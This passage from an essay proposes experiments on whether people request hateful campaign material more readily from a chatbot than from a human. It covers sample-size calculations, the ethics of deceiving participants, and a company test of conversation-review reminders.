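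A better experiment would recruit people who already oppose, for example, a hostel for asylum seekers in their town. Each would have 20 minutes to plan a campaign by text chat with an assistant. Researchers would tell half that the assistant was a person and half that it was a chatbot. Both groups would get the same scripted replies, so they would differ only in what they believed about the assistant. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in would score the hatred, threats and dehumanizing language in that person's requests.

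The researchers could also vary the other restraints. They would have the assistant refuse some people's first hateful request and see who tried again. They would tell some participants that a moderator would read the chat, and others that only the research team would. They would ask about guilt at the end, because asking earlier might make people behave better. To avoid producing real propaganda, they would stop the session before the assistant wrote anything.

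It would take a lot of people. Suppose that 1% of participants would request hateful material from a human and 2% from a chatbot. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between these two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the study would need about 2,300 people per group, or 4,600 in all, before adding any variations. Köbis and colleagues needed far fewer because a large minority of their participants were willing to cheat. A smaller study might find no difference just because so few people made hateful requests.

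The design also has ethical and practical problems. It requires lying to participants about who is helping them, which Köbis and colleagues avoided. People who know they are in a study may hide their worst impulses, and committed extremists are unlikely to sign up. We would therefore learn more about people with ordinary prejudices, though they may be the people for whom embarrassment matters most.

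A chatbot company could run a simpler test on real users by randomly showing some of them a reminder that staff may review conversations, then comparing how often each group asked for prohibited material. This would show whether fear of exposure restrains people who know they are talking to a machine, though it wouldn't compare a machine with a human. The company would also have to check whether the reminder made users leave, since some might take the same requests to a service that keeps no records.
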